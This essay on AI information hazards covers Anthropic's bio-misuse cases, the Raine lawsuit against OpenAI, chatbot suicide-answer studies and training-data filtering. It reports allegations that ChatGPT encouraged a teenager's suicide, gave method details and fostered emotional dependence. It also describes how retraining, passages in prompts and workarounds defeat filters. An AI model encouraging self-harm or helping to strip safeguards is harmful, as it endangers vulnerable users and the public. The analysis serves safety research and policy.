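In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved making viruses more dangerous, one concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific biological agents, so other researchers cannot check its judgement.

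The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended any harm. Their work could also have led to vaccines or medicines. In the two cases about venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers in countries of concern are using its models for work that could serve military ends, but does not present them as a sign of an imminent attack.

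Claude helped some users much more than others. The classifiers limited one virus researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly helped with data analysis and study design over several weeks. Another user had the much more capable Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. These users already had training and laboratories, so an experiment on novices is weak evidence of how much Claude helped them. Tacit knowledge is also much less of an obstacle for a virologist than for a novice.

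Anthropic's earlier precautions were mainly meant to stop novices from copying known weapons. Tests had shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help an experienced scientist with dangerous research. By September 2026 the company could no longer rule this out for its newest models, and it had restricted a wide range of biological questions in recent models such as Claude Fable 5.

### What the precautions cost

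Critics can point out that the evidence of harm is thin. The Journal's investigation described dangerous answers, but the accounts of it don't mention anyone who used one to make a weapon. The laboratory trial did not find that AI increased the share of novices who completed the core tasks, and the scientists in Anthropic's cases may have had entirely peaceful aims. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom think that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Their expectation, though widely shared, does not show that harm has occurred.

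The usual reply is that a pandemic could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability would matter. This argument resembles Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, and it has the same weakness if nobody can estimate the probability. Here, however, the trials provide some evidence. They suggest that AI helps substantially with planning and perhaps modestly with lab work, which is a reason for some precautions but doesn't show how strict they should be.

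The precautions also get in the way of useful research. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and so may someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company's models should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. That concern was reasonable whatever their motives, though The Decoder notes that critics accuse OpenAI of putting commercial interests ahead of safety.

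Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent questions if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose users ask a million questions about biology, 100 of them in order to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will block 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 innocent ones. A more lenient classifier would block fewer innocent questions but let more dangerous ones through.

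Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot solve this problem, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company favours giving full access only to people it has vetted. By February 2026 it had agreed to exempt from the classifiers up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company, a few hundred other people, and a separate service for US officials with security clearances. These exemptions help established companies more than a small laboratory that has no one to arrange one.

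Vetting also offers limited protection. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have passed vetting without lying about their intentions.

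## Suicide information and the death of Adam Raine

Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide may be in danger, whereas someone who asks how to make a poison may endanger other people. Under "non-malicious users", the DeepMind paper *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* gives the example of a user who asks for the most reliable method of suicide. It calls a truthful answer "correct but poor" because the model misses the chance to recommend a helpline and may contribute to the user's self-harm.

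Somebody in a suicidal crisis may want something that they would not have wanted a month earlier and would not want a month later. A fact that makes it easier to act during the crisis can therefore harm the person who asked for it. The result in decision theory that free information cannot be expected to leave a person worse off does not cover such a case, because it assumes that people judge outcomes by the same values when they choose as they do later.

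### What Adam Raine's parents allege

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him detailed information about methods. They also allege that it told him how to hide evidence of an earlier attempt and offered to draft a suicide note.

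The complaint, quoted in Duffy (2025), *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*, also alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam" and displaced his family and friends. Adam had used it for just over six months.

The parents also accuse OpenAI of failing to act on what it knew. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages, but that ChatGPT only sometimes offered crisis resources. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Distress is harder for a program to recognise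 than copied text, but if OpenAI's systems did flag 377 messages, the main problem was the company's response rather than detection.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the family would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

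### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

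Even if all of this is true, it doesn't settle the case, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given Adam dangerous information, in other replies or in the same ones. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but a dangerous answer may also do the most harm to someone already at risk.

According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. This is evidence against the claim that the chatbot had entirely replaced them, and it should also have made the danger clearer to anyone reviewing the conversations.

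Outsiders have had little chance to check either account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which need more context, and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only a portion of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision.

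### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others and paused all of them until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported this step and the Raines had opposed it. By 1 December, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

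A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability but not necessarily from a claim of negligence. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. They have reason to emphasise the chatbot's design over the facts it disclosed, because American courts have generally been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product.

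### Four kinds of alleged harm

The Raines' allegations describe several kinds of harm, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of harm | What the Raines allege | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual information | ChatGPT gave Adam details about methods and about hiding an earlier attempt | Withhold those details |
| Encouragement | It validated his suicidal thoughts and offered to draft a note | Train the model not to endorse such thoughts |
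| Emotional dependence | It displaced his family and friends | Change the features that foster attachment |
| Failure to direct him to help | It offered crisis resources only sometimes, and OpenAI did not stop the conversations | Refer the user to help, end the exchange or alert someone |

Only the factual information about suicide methods is an information hazard. If OpenAI had removed all of it from ChatGPT, the chatbot could still have agreed with a teenager's despair, taken the place of his friends and failed to mention a helpline. In another of the coordinated cases, Zane Shamblin's family alleges that when he told ChatGPT it was time to end his life, it replied with praise and a farewell, neither of which included information about how to die.

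Encouragement can also come from the way a chatbot presents true facts. The newest case in the proceeding concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death by describing how ancient philosophers such as Seneca died. A textbook can report Seneca's death without much danger, but a romantic account of it carries a risk that Bostrom would call an evocation hazard. His catalogue therefore includes some cases near the border between information and encouragement, but not simple approval, which tells the listener nothing new about the world.

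The harms may also reinforce one another. Information about methods may have more influence when it comes from something the user regards as a close friend, after weeks of sympathetic conversation. A jury may therefore be unable to tell how much each harm contributed, even with the full transcripts.

The lawyers who asked the court to coordinate the cases focused mainly on users' relationship with ChatGPT. Their petition lists features that they say foster dependence, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT gave people information about how to harm themselves. A safety team that treated these cases only as information hazards would work on that allegation and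 could miss the features said to foster dependence.

### OpenAI's argument about misuse

OpenAI also argued that if the death can be attributed to any cause, Adam's own conduct was at least partly responsible. Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* quotes the filing, in which OpenAI cites his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This argument is a fallback in case the court rejects OpenAI's main argument that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

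OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also says Adam worked around its filters. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

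Misuse in this contractual sense means breaking a company's rules for its product. In discussions of AI risk, misuse usually means using a model with intent to harm others. Someone who asks for help to poison a colleague misuses the model in both senses. A student who shares an account to get help with homework may break the rules without meaning harm. A suicidal person who asks about methods breaks OpenAI's rule, even though the rule is supposed to protect them.

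The choice between these meanings affects what a company should do. Banning someone who wants to poison a colleague may protect the colleague, but banning a suicidal user protects nobody else and may end the only conversation in which that person has mentioned suicidal thoughts. A company that counts both as "misuse" in its safety statistics may also appear to face more malicious users than it does.

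Product liability law generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse that they can foresee. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for suicide is evidence that it foresaw this misuse, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the use was unforeseeable. OpenAI can reply that the rule was a precaution, and that someone who deliberately gets around safeguards bears some of the responsibility.

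That argument is weaker when the user is a 16-year-old in crisis, who is unlikely to weigh his obligations under the terms of use. It is stronger if Adam needed an elaborate trick to get around the filters than if a simple excuse was enough. A California jury can divide responsibility between the two sides, so the argument might reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

### How three chatbots answered questions about suicide

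On the day the Raines sued, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues wrote 30 hypothetical questions, and clinicians helped sort them into five levels of self-harm risk, from very low to very high. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 attempts. They then checked whether each reply answered the question directly.

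The chatbots did well at both extremes of risk. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered very-low-risk questions, and none of the three chatbots answered very-high-risk ones. McBain calls the second result "quite reassuring" in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

Between these extremes, ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbots gave direct answers to some questions about methods but did not always directly answer people seeking therapeutic help. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that their answers were less consistent for questions of intermediate risk. The drop from 78 per cent to zero for the highest-risk questions suggests that ChatGPT's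 safeguards detected the most explicit questions but not others that clinicians also considered dangerous.

The figure of 78 per cent could arise in two ways. ChatGPT might have answered each high-risk question 78 times out of 100. A user who asked the same question three times would then have about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one direct answer (1 − 0.22³). Or ChatGPT might have answered most of the questions every time and never answered the rest. Repeating a question would then make no difference, but asking a different one might. Developers would have to make the model more consistent in the first case and change which questions it recognises in the second.

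The rate of direct answers is also an incomplete measure of safety. A bare refusal and a sympathetic reply with a helpline number both avoid answering the question, but they are very different for someone in distress. Direct answers are not always harmful, and a question about suicide statistics may need one.

The study tested single questions, but Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. McBain told Fortune (2025) that conversations that begin innocuously "can evolve in various directions", and that it is unclear whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship. A model that passes a test of 30 separate questions could still fail late in a long conversation. Newer models have since replaced the ones the study tested, so its percentages are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave.

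### The same question from different people

A chatbot can't reliably tell whether someone asking which suicide methods are most dangerous is a clinician, a worried parent or a person at risk. The clinician may be judging how urgently a patient needs care, and the parent may be deciding what to lock away.

But these people need different things, which makes the problem easier than it first appears. A parent can make a home safer without knowing which danger is greatest, so a chatbot can recommend securing everything on a general list and leave out any comparison. A clinician does need the comparison but can get it from professional sources. The person in danger needs a reply that takes the distress seriously and offers a way to reach someone. In the United States, for example, people can call or text the 988 crisis line at any time.

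Leaving out the comparison slows down a clinician in a hurry and may make the chatbot less useful to a researcher or novelist. Much of the information is public, but suicidal crises are often brief, so even a short delay in finding it may matter. That possible benefit seems to outweigh the clinician's lost time.

Refusing every question that mentions suicide would be much worse, because it would turn away people who have lost a relative, or who want to know the warning signs or how to talk to a friend. It might also teach someone in danger that the subject is forbidden. The DeepMind researchers warned in 2021 that simple solutions to information hazards might introduce new forms of censorship or hide useful information. In the RAND study, chatbots hesitated over therapeutic questions, which suggests that they were already withholding useful information while answering some dangerous questions.

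McBain proposes a minimum standard under which chatbots never explain how to die by suicide or self-harm and never write a suicide note. This would address the factual information and some of the encouragement, and chatbots could still talk with users about what is wrong. It would do less about emotional dependence, which can grow through conversations that contain nothing a filter should block.

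### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, the month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if ChatGPT determines that a child may be in distress. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts. It was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which could find failures that tests using single questions miss.

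Most of these changes address the failure to direct people to help, so they could work even when a user already has dangerous information, whether from ChatGPT or elsewhere. However, a false alert may expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent, and teenagers who expect alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to another.

OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families", which shows that people are using the controls but not that the controls prevent harm. Parents who see no danger also have little reason to turn them on. Mathias Habib's father said the family was never worried about ChatGPT. His lawsuit alleges that in March 2026, six months after OpenAI introduced the controls, Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

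## Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

Developers can remove dangerous text from the training data so that a model never learns, for example, how to make a poison. A chatbot that only refuses to explain the method may still have it in its weights. A user who finds the right wording may extract it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

### How developers filter training text

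The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Define the hazardous topic, often by collecting examples of dangerous and harmless documents.
2. Have a program score every document in the training data for how hazardous it seems.
3. Drop the documents that score above a chosen threshold and replace them with harmless ones.
4. Train one model on the filtered text and, for comparison, another on the unfiltered text.
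5. Test both models on hazardous knowledge and on ordinary knowledge.

The first three steps also create an information hazard, because a list of dangerous topics or a set of discarded documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published the filter from *Deep Ignorance* but withheld the documents it removed.

Like a classifier that screens users' questions, a filter that looks for rare hazardous documents mostly removes harmless ones. If 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest removes about 105 harmless documents for each hazardous one. With *b* for the share of documents that are hazardous, *t* for the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* for the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags:

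harmless documents removed per hazardous one = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*t* × *b*)

A filter is most likely to wrongly remove documents that resemble the hazardous ones, such as papers about vaccines. Wrongly removing 1 per cent of the training documents would hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly, but if biology makes up 5 per cent of the documents and all the mistakes are there, the filter removes a fifth of the biology.

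A second, more careful check can restore many of these documents. If it clears 90 per cent of the harmless documents that the filter flagged and 5 per cent of the hazardous ones, the developer loses only about 11 harmless documents for each hazardous one. However, the share of hazardous documents that reach the model rises from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The more often a fact appears in the training data, the harder it is to remove. If 20 documents contain the same dangerous fact and a filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it will catch all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The model may not learn the fact from a single surviving mention, but it might from several.

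Developers can also remove only the dangerous tokens (words or parts of words) and keep the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. Removing tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and filtering worked better in larger models. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

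### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to relate to biological threats but be harmless in themselves.

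Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

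WMDP-Bio turned out to be a poor test of knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, although random guessing among four answers would get only 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped 

questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

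The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred.

This is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it is not a high barrier in absolute terms. The retraining used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker who could afford that could probably afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power, because WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. That protection would be weaker if an attacker could collect published papers instead.

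The filtered models could still use hazardous text in their prompts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that the models could read a passage but doesn't show whether they could combine a dozen papers into a working plan.

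*Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, had the opposite strengths.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on hazardous text | Resists for up to 10,000 rounds | Fails much sooner |
| Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Supplying a hazardous passage with the question | Fails | Resists |
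| Retraining and supplying a passage | Fails | Fails |

A model with both protections resisted more of the attacks than a model with either one alone, but it also failed when the researchers retrained it and supplied a passage. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe, and worries that companies treat it as if it did.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with none. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

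### Anthropic's smaller effect

In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

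(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

If the models knew the answers to some of the questions and guessed the rest, these scores imply that the unfiltered model knew about 11.6 per cent of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7 per cent. Neither knew much, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge. The filter also removed a smaller share of the hazardous knowledge than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

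Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They used a much smaller model for that and had Claude check the documents it flagged. This combination did not reduce hazardous knowledge, and the small model worked better alone. Claude had written the test documents, and real web pages may have been different enough to make the test misleading.

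Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering training data to protect against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing only the most directly relevant information had little effect, and that removing enough to make a difference would probably make the models much less useful to scientists. Wei didn't publish the experiments behind this judgement, so other researchers can't tell whether a better filter would have changed it.

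### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

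Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
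| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Its score was 47.7 percentage points higher than the predecessor's and would have been 57.2 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

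General programming skill probably explains much of the rest. Somebody who understands how a program manages its memory can often work out how to make it fail without having read a guide to hacking. A computer also shows at once whether an attempt has worked, so a model can read the error message and try again. It is much harder to work out from general principles which mutation makes a particular virus spread more easily, because that depends on experiments.

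O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but not on general tendencies. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Hacking seems to combine precise facts, such as the details of a known flaw, with a general skill that a model can learn from ordinary code.

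Kimi is an imperfect test of this explanation, however, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and removed security material only from the later training. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had already learnt about hacking. A model trained from the beginning without such material might have scored lower. K3 was fairly weak at hacking even before the new training. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American study in July, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models.

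Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On Moonshot's test, the removal took the model from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it. But an open model that doesn't extend the frontier can still be as dangerous as closed models were a few months earlier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the released model was the first open-weight model to match an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated computer networks.

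### Viral genomes and access to biological data

Some models learn from DNA instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model predicted those sequences poorly.

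The omitted genomes are in public databases, and anyone can download Evo 2. James Black and colleagues retrained it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The retrained model was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape the immune system, though only slightly better than chance. This shows that an outsider can undo at least part of the exclusion, though these abilities fall far short of designing a working virus.

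Restricting access to the data would make such retraining harder. In 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would remain open, but scientists would need approval to use the most sensitive data, which might include new measurements of how particular mutations change a virus's ability to spread.

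Such a rule would apply to every developer, including those who would never filter voluntarily, and it would also keep the data from people who work without AI. It can do little about genomes that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it makes most sense for data not yet produced. It would burden researchers, especially those in poorer countries or small institutions, who may wait longer for approval during an outbreak, when they need the data most.

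### Removing knowledge after training

A developer who discovers hazardous knowledge in a finished model may not want to retrain it from scratch. *Unlearning* methods are meant to remove the knowledge after training. One approach reverses the usual training by adjusting the weights to make the dangerous text less likely. Another is to look for the parts of the model most involved in the topic and alter them. Circuit breaking is also an unlearning method.

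Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can repeat it as new dangers emerge. But it often hides knowledge without destroying it. In *Deep Ignorance*, retraining on encyclopedia articles without hazardous biology quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking. A company that customises an unlearned model could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. Unlearning can also damage useful abilities, because each weight contributes to many different answers.

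Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio have tried to separate hazardous knowledge from a model's other knowledge during training. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes their method, GRAM, which adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but when it trains on virology text, GRAM freezes the general weights and updates only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group, or keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of groups kept or deleted. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version.

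GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the removal was about as hard to undo with a small amount of retraining. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone with a real task. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. Like filtering, GRAM depends on separating dangerous knowledge from general knowledge, which Anthropic acknowledges may sometimes be impossible.

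### The nuclear classifier

For nuclear weapons, Anthropic monitors conversations. In August 2025 it announced a classifier built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier is meant to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

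The NNSA spent a year testing Claude and then wrote a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share with Anthropic, since it could not share the secrets themselves. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and, to protect its users' conversations, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

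These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful, whereas dangerous nuclear questions are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 9 per cent chance of wrongly flagging none of those 80. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

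A classifier leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep it out, so a classifier offers no protection if somebody steals the weights. It also can't protect an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the classifier. But Anthropic can update a classifier within days if it misses something. A classifier can also use the whole conversation as context, while a training filter has to be applied to a document, such as a physics textbook, before anyone knows who will ask about it.

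### Lost research, private control and search tools

Removing knowledge most directly hinders people who would use it for protection, such as vaccine developers. In computing, finding and repairing a program's flaws takes the same skill as attacking it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, but its removal of security material presumably made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this too.

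A developer could reduce this drawback by offering two models, a filtered one for the public and a copy with further training on the removed documents for approved scientists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for closed models, in which the developer keeps sensitive texts in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use a passage it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. Neither arrangement helps scientists the developer has not approved, and vetting has its own weaknesses, as the history of the Soviet weapons programme suggests.

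Filtering also lets private companies decide what information to leave out of their models' training data, usually without disclosing what they removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no major developer had given precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked.

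Users can see a refusal and complain about it. A gap in a model's knowledge is harder to notice, because the model may say that it doesn't know or make something up. Filtering that keeps a model from learning about a toxin could as easily keep a government's chatbot from learning about a massacre. This is a stronger objection to secret filtering than to filtering in general, since the books and papers remain available to anyone who looks for them. Companies could publish the subjects they filter, the share of documents they remove and the effect on the model's scores on ordinary tests, without publishing the documents. Outsiders would still have to trust that the removed documents fit the description, and Bostrom's reasons for distrusting official secrecy apply to companies too.

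Search tools may be a bigger problem for filtering than either of these objections. If a model can find a paper on the web and understand it, removing the paper from the training data achieves much less. Wei expects this problem to grow as models do more of their own research. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool to find the information without the model. This reply, like OpenAI's argument about public information, is less convincing when the answer is spread over many technical papers.

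A company that runs its own chatbot can apply the same filter to web pages before the model reads them, but someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine without the filter. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore gives the most protection when the hazardous knowledge is hard to find online and hard to work out from general science.
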